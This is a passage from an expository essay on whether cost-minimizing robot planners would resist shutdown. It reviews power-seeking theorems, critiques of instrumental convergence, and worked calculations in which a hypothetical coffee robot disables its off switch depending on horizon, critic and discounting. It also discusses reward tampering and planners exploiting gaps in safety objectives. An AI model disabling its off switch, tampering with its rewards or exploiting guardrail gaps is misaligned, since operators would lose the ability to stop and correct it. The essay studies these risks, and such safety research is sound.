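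His reason is that the planner searches for low scores, including those that result from errors. The frozen network can be wrong about scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic can be wrong about the later cost of plans unlike any in its records. Suppose, in an invented example, that every candidate plan has a true cost of 20. For ordinary plans, the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 1,000 leads somewhere unfamiliar, where the standard deviation is 10. A search of 100 plans picks an unfamiliar one about 4% of the time. A search of 10,000 plans contains about ten unfamiliar ones. The critic typically underestimates the cost of the best-scoring unfamiliar plan by about 15, compared with about 4 for the best-scoring ordinary plan, so the search picks an unfamiliar plan about 97% of the time. With the same critic, a more thorough search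 is more likely to choose a plan whose cost the critic estimates poorly.

An unfamiliar plan may be harmless, and a tabletop robot arm can't do much that is strange. Byrnes expects the problem to become serious once machines can invent technology, because the range of possible plans is then enormous. An obvious fix is to penalize plans that lead into unfamiliar situations. He sees some promise in this, but thinks the simple versions would also stop the machine from learning new things or doing research.

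A commenter on the post noted that LeCun's cost module takes the world model's internal state as input rather than camera images. Byrnes agreed that this might help the cost function generalize to new situations, but objected that people would then have to rate lists of numbers whose meaning they don't know. He also asked how the cost function can be immutable if the world model keeps learning, since the meaning of the cost function's inputs would change. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this problem by freezing its encoder, but the encoder then can't learn anything new.

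This is why Byrnes calls the choice of intrinsic cost an open technical problem. The machine would have to stay controllable while being competent enough for human-level research. He doubts that testing and patching would solve the problem, since the next error could be anywhere. He thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains somehow produce kindness, though perhaps only in someone who grows up with a human body among other people. He thinks researchers should solve this problem before they work on the rest of the architecture.

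Byrnes's argument about hunger and pain is the stronger one. It needs only a planner that predicts how people affect its battery or its body, and it applies to terms LeCun has proposed. The argument about kindness depends on Byrnes's guess about the implementation. LeCun could have a better one in mind, but the burden is on the designers to produce it.

### Leventov's modified design

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, Roman Leventov proposed adding an Altruism Controller, which would track how much the kindness terms contribute to a plan's cost compared with terms such as power and resources. The normal ratio would differ between levels of planning. Saving power usually matters most when the robot plans how to move its arm, while a plan for a whole day should depend mainly on whether people end up happy. If a day-long plan depended unusually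 heavily on power or resources, the controller would make the robot replan at a higher level or reconfigure the network that proposes plans.

The controller might catch a robot that manoeuvres to keep its battery full, but it would probably miss the coffee robot disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch improves the plan by lowering the expected cost of missing coffee. That ordinary task term would also dominate in a plan that left the switch alone, so the statistics would look normal.

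Leventov wrote that his design's controller could fail, and that if the robot could tamper with its own parts, "all bets are off", even for the supposedly immutable cost. He defended the design on the grounds that no other practical approach to alignment offers proof of safety either.

He also suggested training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning, but acknowledged that people disagree about these. A commenter on the post objected that even if only one person's opinion mattered, it would still be unclear, even vaguely, what code to write. Leventov answered with a longer proposal, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training on the outputs* (2023), in which the planner's action networks learn from the outputs of an aligned language-model agent. This version is more concrete, but it assumes that someone has already solved the alignment problem for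 the language model.

### Bengio on goal-directed planning

When Yoshua Bengio moderated the 2019 debate, he thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle badly specified objectives. He has since become much more pessimistic. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that giving an AI goals that avoid conflict with people is difficult and may be intractable. They expect self-preservation to emerge mainly because it is useful for almost any goal, without requiring malice or an explicit survival term.

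Bengio and his coauthors also explain why a safety goal might not be enough. They say a perfectly specified one would keep the risk low, but a complete description of unacceptable behaviour would have to cover an exponentially large number of cases, so real descriptions have gaps. When the safety goal gets in the way of the main goal, a capable planner does better by finding a gap, much as companies find legal ways to avoid tax. A stronger planner finds more gaps, so the same small error in the safety goal does more damage as planning improves. This applies Byrnes's point about search to guardrails, and it directly challenges LeCun's plan to add terms as problems come up. Bengio and his coauthors accept that no guarantee will be perfect, and they cite aviation as a field that already works without perfect guarantees. Aviation keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion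 flight hours, but nobody can yet measure the risk from AI with anything like that precision.

The most extreme scenario in the paper is reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that records its rewards. An agent trained to maximize reward could then give itself the highest reward at every step forever, so it would always have a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun's point that a robot's self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee would not apply, because this agent's task never ends.

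Whether a planner with a fixed cost faces the same problem depends on what the cost measures. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot whose goal is to maximize an internal counter of wins can skip the chess and raise the counter, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games. Planners in the V-JEPA family compare predicted camera features with those of a photograph, so their cost is more like the counter. In principle, such a planner could reach a low cost by holding a copy of the photograph in front of its camera.

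Bengio and his coauthors list short-horizon planning among several ways to reduce the risk, along with narrower knowledge, a smaller range of actions and a separate AI that checks each action. They call systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous because any plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time. That reason doesn't apply to a two-step detour to a switch. They add that developers are working to extend planning horizons, since a system that plans further ahead can do more useful jobs.

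Their preferred solution goes further and removes the goal. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep a world model and answer questions about it with probabilities, but would not choose actions to achieve anything. In terms of the planning loop, it keeps the predictions and drops the cost and the search. Bengio sees the danger in using a world model to select actions for a goal, not in the model itself. The paper warns that people could rebuild an agent from Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

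Much of the paper's evidence comes from language models in test scenarios, and it is of little use for understanding planners that minimize a fixed cost. The argument about gaps in the safety goal still applies to those planners, because it requires only a search and an imperfect objective.

### Goals, resources and access

Omohundro and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to other subgoals, but the argument is not equally strong for each.

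The case for keeping the goal unchanged is the closest to the case for staying on. If the operators give the coffee robot a new cost function for making tea, the robot keeps working but never brings the coffee. Over 100 steps, its cost under the old function is 100, the same as after a shutdown. Bostrom thinks an unchanged goal can matter more than survival for software that can copy itself. If an identical second robot takes over whenever the first is off, switching off the first only delays the coffee, whereas changing the goal of both means no coffee at all. To have a reason to protect its goal, the planner must also predict that its later actions depend on the stored cost function, which is harder to learn than the effect of a power switch. Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions, in which agents would deliberately change their goals so that others could trust them to carry out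 a threat or keep a promise.

Self-improvement is more useful the longer a system expects to run, because a faster algorithm helps at every later step. Omohundro expected capable systems to treat any barrier to changing their own code as a problem to work around. But a robot with ten steps of work left has little time to make up for the effort of an upgrade. Bostrom also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own.

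A planner's reason to acquire resources depends on how much its goal can use. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. It could still spend unlimited resources checking its count, but only if it didn't have to give up anything it valued. He also says that agents without cheap technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may not find more resources worth acquiring. Both limits apply to robots today, so the argument for unlimited acquisition is much weaker for them than the argument for avoiding shutdown.

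Access to more machines or permissions has a simple mathematical argument behind it. If $A$ is the set of plans available now and $A'$ is a larger set that contains all of them, then

$$\min_{\text{plans in } A'} J \;\le\; \min_{\text{plans in } A} J.$$

More options can never make the best plan worse, but they improve it only if one of the new plans beats all the old ones. A password to the building's network is worthless to the coffee robot if the corridor is clear and nobody will switch it off. If the network also carries the shutdown command, the password is worth as much as Russell's button. The inequality also applies only to the best plan, whereas a real planner picks the plan that looks best. As in the example with unfamiliar plans, more options give the search more chances to pick a plan whose cost the critic has badly underestimated.

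## The power-seeking theorems, and the case that they do not settle what one planner does

Russell's calculation is about one robot with one goal, but Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, so checking it requires a way of counting them. Researchers have proved several theorems based on such counts since 2019. They hold only under particular conditions, which matter a great deal for a planner with a bounded horizon. Philosophers also dispute whether we can learn anything from a count of goals about a machine whose goal somebody has already chosen.

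### Counting goals instead of choosing one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. They cite LeCun and Zador's essay among the writings that attribute worries about power-seeking to treating machines like people. They set out to show that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't require human-like instincts.

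Turner and colleagues start with a Markov decision process that has no rewards yet. For each policy starting in state $s$, they record the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits counting less according to the discount factor. Given a reward for each state, a policy's value is the sum over all states of the state's reward multiplied by its recorded visits. The set of visit records available from $s$ therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever it is later rewarded for. The off state has only one record, because every policy that starts there stays there forever.

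They then define a state's POWER as how well an agent could do from it, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected reward that any policy can get from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

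These values depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward is for being off, the off state has the highest POWER. To avoid choosing which functions to average, Turner and colleagues use orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. A tie meets this definition, so they need further conditions to show that strictly more members favour one action.

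A small version of Pac-Man illustrates the count. The player can die, end up with a cherry or end up with an apple, and these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so staying alive is best in the other four.

### What holds at which discount factor

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at any discount factor from 0 to 1. It applies when the records of state visits available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set of records into part of the first, with the same timing and probabilities. Most reward functions then favour the action that leaves more options open.

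Few real choices are that symmetrical, and Turner and colleagues themselves call the symmetries hard to satisfy. The coffee robot's choice lacks them. Setting out straight away leads to coffee with probability 0.9 and to shutdown with probability 0.1. If nothing is left to chance once the switch is disabled, no later course of action has that mixture of outcomes, so no relabelling can produce the copy. Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't apply to the robot's choice at any discount factor.

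Their Theorem 6.13 needs much less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Spending two steps or two thousand at the switch doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, so only the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run matters. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set.

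Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain. If the agent could also remain in at least two other states, then no orbit has a majority in favour of remaining in the given one, and some have a majority against it. The corollary is about where the agent ends up, so a robot could still pass through a resting place in the middle of a room, but not through the off state, which it can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

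In the coffee robot's case, let $R_{\text{best}}$ be the reward of the best state in which it could remain and $R_{\text{off}}$ the reward of the off state. Disabling the switch first gives a long-run average reward of $R_{\text{best}}$, while setting out immediately gives $0.9\,R_{\text{best}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{off}}$. The difference is $0.1\,(R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{off}})$, so disabling the switch is better for every reward function except those that make being off at least as good as remaining in any other state.

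Turner and colleagues did not prove the shutdown result for discount factors below 1. They proved that POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. However, an action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal, and their appendix contains an environment in which such an action is a detour for most reward functions. They leave open which actions are optimal near 1, as a topic for future work. Their suggestion that optimal policies would gather resources at the expense of other agents is a conjecture.

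The shutdown result doesn't cover a planner with a bounded horizon of H steps, which has to recover the cost of a two-step detour within those steps.

### Planners that are not optimal

Real planners also fall short of optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the count doesn't depend on optimality. Its theorem concerns procedures that take in parameters, such as a reward function, and pick an outcome. Such a procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if some shuffle of the parameters turns every case where it picks from $A$ into one where it picks from $B$. If $n$ different shuffles do this and no two ever give the same result, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

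A procedure is not retargetable if it always takes the same action or is too weak to reach the outcomes in $B$. Turner and Tadepalli's example of weakness is DQN, a learning algorithm that never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. No reshuffling of the rewards would make it leave. They expect better algorithms, including planning algorithms that reliably find high-scoring results, to be more retargetable. V-JEPA 2-AC already fits the definition for the scenes it can reach, because a new goal photograph produces a new plan.

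We can work out the share exactly for a planner that reaches whichever final state costs least. Suppose shutdown is one of $n+1$ possible end states, all with different costs. There are $(n+1)!$ ways to distribute the costs, and the off state gets the lowest one in $n!$ of them:

$$\frac{n!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With $n = 4$, shutdown is cheapest in 24 of 120 permutations, or 1/5. With $n = 999$, it is cheapest in 1/1000.

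The requirement that all costs differ is important. Suppose there are five end states, including the off state, and the cost is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other four, as when only delivered coffee counts. Shuffling the costs gives five versions. In four of them the off state costs 1, so the planner has a reason to avoid it. Now suppose the cost is 1 in one state, such as standing on a wet floor, and 0 in the other four. In four of the five versions the off state costs 0, the lowest possible cost, so the planner has no reason to avoid it. The share of versions with an incentive to avoid shutdown is 4/5 for the first cost function and 1/5 for the second, even though both use the same five states and the same two numbers.

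The counting argument also applies to planners with a short horizon. In Montezuma's Revenge the player starts with five possible actions. A greedy procedure, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, avoids any particular one of them, such as climbing down the ladder, in at least 4/5 of the permutations. But this result covers only the choice of action, not its later consequences. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player dies unless it climbs down. Under most reward functions, the greedy procedure would then do something else and die, while a procedure that looks further ahead would usually survive. A one-step planner tends to avoid shutdown only if it could reach shutdown in its next step. Turner and Tadepalli describe procedures that are retargetable only over immediate actions as less worrying but also less useful.

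### When the cost has already been chosen

An engineer who builds a planner chooses one reward function from an orbit. The proportion of the others that would make the planner avoid shutdown doesn't change what this one makes it do. Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions, but this means only that most permutations of a given function favour keeping options open. They also accept that we have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find the members of the orbit that don't encourage bad behaviour.

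The philosopher David Thorstad pressed this objection furthest in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He describes an agent in an environment with eight states. It values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2, so it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with another state's value gives an agent that would avoid shutdown, but the original agent will still shut itself down. Thorstad thinks the theorem could still matter if the agent had nearly ended up with one of the shuffled sets of values, but he doubts that it had. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not nearly end up with those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of permutations that favor crime without making the person any more likely to commit one.

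Thorstad's objection is correct about any planner whose cost function we can read. We can tell whether the coffee robot disables its switch by calculating its cost, which is 19 if it sets out directly and 12 if it disables the switch first, and the theorems' permutations add nothing to this. But the calculation still shows an incentive to avoid shutdown. The objection removes one argument that planners will avoid shutdown, without giving a reason to expect that they won't.

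His example of a person is also a poor match for a planner with a fixed cost. He expects intelligent agents to learn reasonable values from imperfect training, and so to see that shutting down is better than harming humanity. A planner with a fixed cost doesn't revise its values, so any good judgment in the cost has to come from its designers. A designer who writes a cost for fetching coffee usually doesn't consider the off state, which then gets the same cost as every other state without coffee. This isn't random, but it creates the same incentive that the count predicts.

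The permutations have a more concrete meaning for planners that take goal images. The user of V-JEPA 2-AC sets the goal by supplying a photograph, so what varies across the orbit is something people do change from task to task. If the robot could finish in $n+1$ scenes, with one photograph for each, and is switched off in only one of them, then it is not switched off in the other $n$ photographs. Such a planner would serve many goals, and being switched off early would interfere with most of them. This reading doesn't require imagining how the robot might have been built differently.

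Even so, users don't choose photographs at random. Also, not every permutation of a distance cost is the distance to some photograph, because similar scenes must have similar costs. Under Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, only permutations that produce a permitted set of parameters count. The count for a real planner should therefore cover the goals people might set, whose number and variety depend on the product.

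In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's 2022 argument that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a network that tries to maximize reward. Reward adjusts the network during training, and the trained network may do something else. This is a serious problem for applying the theorems to most trained systems, but it matters much less for a cost-minimizing planner, whose search ranks every candidate by its cost each time it acts. Turner and Tadepalli also note that avoiding deactivation can be what people want, as with a robotic cartographer.

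### Dreamland

Thorstad also considers replacing the single off state with a network called Dreamland, in which every state leads to every other in one step and none leads out. These states can stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions make it optimal to enter Dreamland.

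Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would treat Dreamland like ordinary shutdown, because counting one sheep is much like counting another. But then they could no longer rely on the number of states, which their argument that agents avoid shutdown depends on.

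With 999 other end states, a single off state has the lowest cost in 1/1000 of the permutations. If we divide the off state into 1,000 separate states by recording the time of shutdown and the position of the robot's arm, one of these has the lowest cost in 1000/1999 of the permutations, or about half, even though the robot and its switch have not changed.

Dividing the off state into 1,000 versions makes no difference for the coffee robot. Its cost is 1 in every state without coffee, including all the off states, so the 19 and the 12 don't change. This supports Thorstad's point that the number of states can't be the source of the incentive.

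Turner and Tadepalli's analysis contains material for a reply. In one version of Montezuma's Revenge, they attach rewards only to the items the player collects (keys, swords, torches and amulets), so they shuffle four weights instead of the rewards for a vast number of possible screens. An algorithm that stays in the first room can collect a key but no sword, and swapping the weights of keys and swords makes it leave. Adding a Dreamland without items would change nothing, because no set of positive weights would make it attractive. The count then depends on which features of the world people might care about, which is a more reasonable basis than the number of states in a diagram, although someone still has to choose the features.

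### What is useful and what an agent does

Thorstad separates Bostrom's claim that certain things, such as survival or money, would help with a wide range of goals from his claim that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The first can be true without the second because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. POWER as Turner and colleagues define it is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which could include saving whales.

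The gap between the two claims is much smaller for a planner, because it disables the switch whenever doing so lowers the predicted total cost. Scruples like Thorstad's would have to be added as terms in that cost. The bank example therefore supports LeCun's guardrails, but it is little evidence of how a planner with only a task cost would behave. Thorstad's doubts also concern catastrophe, which is a much larger outcome than a detour to a switch.

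In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow considers what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires and treat them as random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to an AI agent whatever its goal, Gallow finds that random desires produce only biases toward particular choices, not guarantees. These biases favor preserving one's desires and making choices that leave more choices for later. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this leads to disempowering people, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. Gallow also warns that it is easy to define power so that its usefulness is trivial, for example as the ability to achieve your ends at no cost.

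Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step. Bostrom's argument assumes that survival or resources "promote" an agent's goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and concludes that neither supports the frightening conclusions. This may well be a problem for a thesis about all possible agents. For a cost-minimizing planner, however, the objective already defines promotion, because a step helps with the planner's goal exactly when the best plan containing that step has a lower expected cost than the best plan without it.

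*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, challenges the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals. If they are right, the argument that an agent will resist modification is weaker than the argument that it will resist shutdown. The requirements of rationality matter less for a planner, which only needs to predict the effect of a changed cost.

These criticisms have had some effect on empirical work. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, says the criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden": researchers who expect a particular system to avoid shutdown need to test whether it does.

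### Tarsney's finite decision trees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He thinks the earlier theorems rest on overly specific conditions. Most assume an agent that adds up rewards over time. The oldest theorem he discusses, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016), assumes a world divided into separate regions. Their agent allocates resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources it yields. A result about that world gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

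Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes a limited number of choices, with chance events along the way, before reaching an outcome. The agent assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected value. This setting suits a planner with a bounded horizon better than an endless future does, if each complete history of costs counts as an outcome. Tarsney treats the agent's values as random and assumes that every outcome has the same prior chance of being valued, that no set of values is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

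Each position in the tree lets the agent achieve a set of probability distributions over outcomes, which Tarsney calls lotteries. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent chooses the first position with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

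Survival fits this description almost exactly. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, the one over what happens without it. Tarsney supposes, with some idealization, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. The coffee robot fits too, because its cost function assigns the same value to being idle and being off.

However, the robot chooses between setting out with a 10% risk of shutdown and spending two steps to remove that risk, not directly between being on and being off. If the horizon is 11 steps, a robot that begins with the switch can't deliver the coffee in time, so each choice offers something the other doesn't. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve this kind of trade-off and that his simplest measures of power will rarely rank them.

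He then proves that no measure of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are five outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other four with equal probability. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving that outcome a probability of 3/7. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 expects 1 in the first position and 6/7 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/4 in the first and 3/7 in the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would choose.

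The two parts of LeCun's cost also differ in how many states satisfy them. Few states satisfy a task term that requires matching a goal photograph, while nearly every state satisfies a guardrail against hurting people, and a robot that is off usually satisfies it best. Any incentive to avoid shutdown is therefore more likely to come from the task term than from the guardrails.

Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent would rank absolute power above its alternatives. He thinks the theory may predict little in a world of many competing agents, like our own. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. A planner could have such a dislike only if its cost function penalized seeking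 power.

### Goals that fit the training

When a system learns its goal from training, the designers choose only the training, and many goals may fit it equally well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to this case. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

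Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, from which it can shut down or continue to other states. It visited none of these states in training, so shuffling their rewards leaves its behaviour in training optimal. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutting down, which it collects once. Let $r_s$ be the reward for a state $s$ to which it can keep returning, and let $v$ be the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted. If the discount factor is high enough, $v$ is greater than 1. For shutdown to be optimal, it must be true that

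$$r_{\text{off}} \ge v\, r_s.$$

If we swap the two rewards, shutting down earns only $r_s$, while returning to $s$ repeatedly earns at least $v\, r_{\text{off}}$, which is larger. The agent therefore avoids shutdown. There is one such swap for each of the $n$ states like $s$, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

This proof assumes that rewards are never negative. The agent collects the reward for being off only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, which favours staying on. For a planner that minimizes costs, if costs stopped accumulating at shutdown, most cost functions would favour the off state, unless the planner could reach a state with a cost at or near 0. If costs continue after shutdown, as they do for the coffee robot, the off state is just another state the planner can remain in, and the share is $1/(n+1)$ again.

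Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this implausible. He imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. Under this assumption, the agent is as likely to have learned a goal that favours stealing the snake as one that favours walking away, and each additional bad option makes walking away less likely. Systems that learn general concepts don't behave like this. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and it might similarly apply what it has learned about obeying requests to a new request to shut down.

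Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely it is to hold. Thorstad's objection is convincing for language models, which learn about theft and snakes from vast amounts of text, but a robot planner trained on short clips of arm movements has much less to generalize from.

For planners, the result is most relevant to the critic, which learns its estimates from recordings. If the robot was never shut down in those recordings, the data don't determine the critic's estimate for the off state. The estimate probably wouldn't be random, though, because on camera a robot switched off in the corridor looks much like one that has paused there. The critic would probably give both the same cost, as if the robot were about to continue on its way. A planner that relied on this estimate would underestimate the cost of being shut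 down, so it might leave its off switch alone.

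## What a bounded planning horizon changes

With a horizon of 100 steps, the coffee robot expects to lower its total cost by 7 by disabling its switch before it sets out. Most of that reduction comes from steps long after the coffee should have arrived, when a robot that is off still incurs a cost. A planner with a shorter horizon doesn't count those steps, so it may have nothing to gain by disabling the switch.

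### The longest horizon that leaves the switch alone

If we replace the 100 steps with H, the expected costs of the robot's two plans are

$$J_{\text{set out}} = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times H, \qquad J_{\text{disable}} = 12.$$

Setting out costs more only when $0.1 \times (H - 10)$ is greater than 2, which means when H is greater than 30.

| Horizon H | Set out straight away | Disable the switch first | Cheaper plan |
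|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 12 | Set out |
| 30 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 50 | 14 | 12 | Disable |
| 100 | 19 | 12 | Disable |

If the horizon H is 10 steps or fewer, every plan costs H, so the planner has no reason to fetch the coffee. When H is from 11 to 29, the robot fetches the coffee and leaves the switch alone. At H = 30, the plans tie.

The same algebra works for other numbers. Let $k$ be the number of steps the task takes, $d$ the number needed to disable the switch and $p$ the chance of shutdown before the task is done. Disabling the switch is cheaper when $p(H-k)$ is greater than $d$, or

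$$H > k + \frac{d}{p}.$$

Resisting shutdown therefore lowers the planner's expected cost only if the horizon exceeds the length of the task by more than $d/p$ steps. If the operators use the switch only 1% of the time, the limit for the coffee robot rises from 30 to 210. If they use it half the time, the limit falls to 14. The limit is lowest for the robots people expect to stop often, which is where they most need a working switch.

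Engineers can also raise the limit by making the switch harder to reach. If disabling it took 10 steps, the limit would be 110. But $d$ is the length of the quickest method the search can find, which may be quicker than any method the engineers thought of. In Russell's problem, pressing the button takes no steps, so $d$ is 0, and any horizon long enough to include the benefit of fetching the coffee also makes pressing the button worthwhile.

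For long tasks, a designer would have to know the task's length almost exactly to choose a safe horizon. If the operators have a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each step of a 100-step task, the chance of shutdown before delivery is about 63%, and $d/p$ is about 3. A horizon of 103 steps is then safe, but at 104 steps disabling the switch becomes the lower-cost plan.

The range of safe planning horizons is also very narrow if the planner scores only the last predicted state, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Time spent at the switch then doesn't affect the score, so the coffee robot would be safe only with a horizon of 10 or 11 steps.

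### Critics, receding horizons and hierarchies

A planner without a critic can't do a task longer than its horizon, so designers who want more useful robots try to make a short search account for a longer future. The methods they use can also bring back the incentive to disable the shutdown switch.

A critic does this most directly. Suppose the coffee robot searches over 20 steps, and its critic adds 30 if the coffee is still missing at the end. Only a robot that is off will still be without coffee by then, so setting out costs

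$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (20 + 30) = 14,$$

while disabling the switch first still costs 12. The robot behaves as if its horizon were 50, although it never simulates anything past step 20. A more accurate critic makes this more likely, since the coffee really will be missing for a long time if nobody switches the robot back on.

Critics often estimate a discounted sum over an endless future. If the planner discounts every step by the same factor $\gamma$, the task length drops out of the comparison, and disabling the switch is cheaper whenever

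$$\gamma^d > 1 - p.$$

The coffee robot therefore disables its switch at any discount factor above about 0.949. At 0.99, a standard value, it does so whether the coffee is 10 steps away or 1,000.

A receding horizon causes a different problem, because the planner's choice can change along the way. Suppose the horizon is 25 steps, the robot can reach its switch in two steps from anywhere (as it could if the switch were on its own body), and the chance of shutdown before delivery stays at 0.1 until the robot arrives. The table compares this receding-horizon robot with one that plans up to a fixed deadline at step 25. Each cell gives the cost of carrying on, then the cost of disabling the switch.

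| Steps left to delivery | Receding horizon of 25 | Fixed deadline at step 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 against 12 | 11.5 against 12 |
| 5 | 7 against 7 | 6.5 against 7 |
| 4 | 6.1 against 6 | 5.5 against 6 |
| 1 | 3.4 against 3 | 2.5 against 3 |

At the start, both robots leave the switch alone. The receding horizon moves forward with each step, so by the time delivery is 4 steps away, the horizon extends 21 steps past delivery instead of 15. The cost of being off has grown, while the cost of disabling the switch is still 2. With a fixed deadline, the horizon always ends 15 steps after delivery, so the robot's choice never changes. A developer who checked only the receding-horizon robot's first plan would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

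This result depends on where the risk lies. A constant risk of 0.1 fits a robot whose operators sit next to its delivery point. If the risk is instead spread evenly over the route, the remaining risk is about 0.04 with 4 steps left, and carrying on costs 4.9, compared with 6 for disabling the switch. The robot then never disables the switch.

The number of steps in a hierarchical planner's search tree is a poor guide to how much time the search covers. If the upper level plans five coarse steps ahead, each covering 10 ordinary steps, its horizon is 50 ordinary steps, so the comparison is 14 against 12 again. The first target it passes down could be a scene in which the robot is 8 steps along the corridor with its switch already disabled. The lower level's short horizon would not stop the robot from disabling the switch, because that level's cost measures only the distance to the target.

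Coarse steps can also keep the robot from disabling the switch. If the upper level can only represent a visit to the switch as one coarse step, disabling it takes 10 ordinary steps instead of 2, and the limit rises to 110. The robot would then leave the switch alone when planning five coarse steps ahead (50 ordinary steps), but not twelve (120), which is still a short search. LeCun's example of an upper-level plan, a trip from New York to Paris, covers most of a day.

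### What being off costs

Everything so far assumes that a robot that is off keeps incurring the cost of missing coffee. To see how much depends on this, let $U$ be the total cost that the planner counts after a shutdown, including anything the critic adds. Suppose that any shutdown comes as the robot sets out, and that the robot can press its own off switch in one step. It has three plans to compare:

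$$J_{\text{set out}} = 9 + 0.1\,U, \qquad J_{\text{disable}} = 12, \qquad J_{\text{press}} = 1 + U.$$

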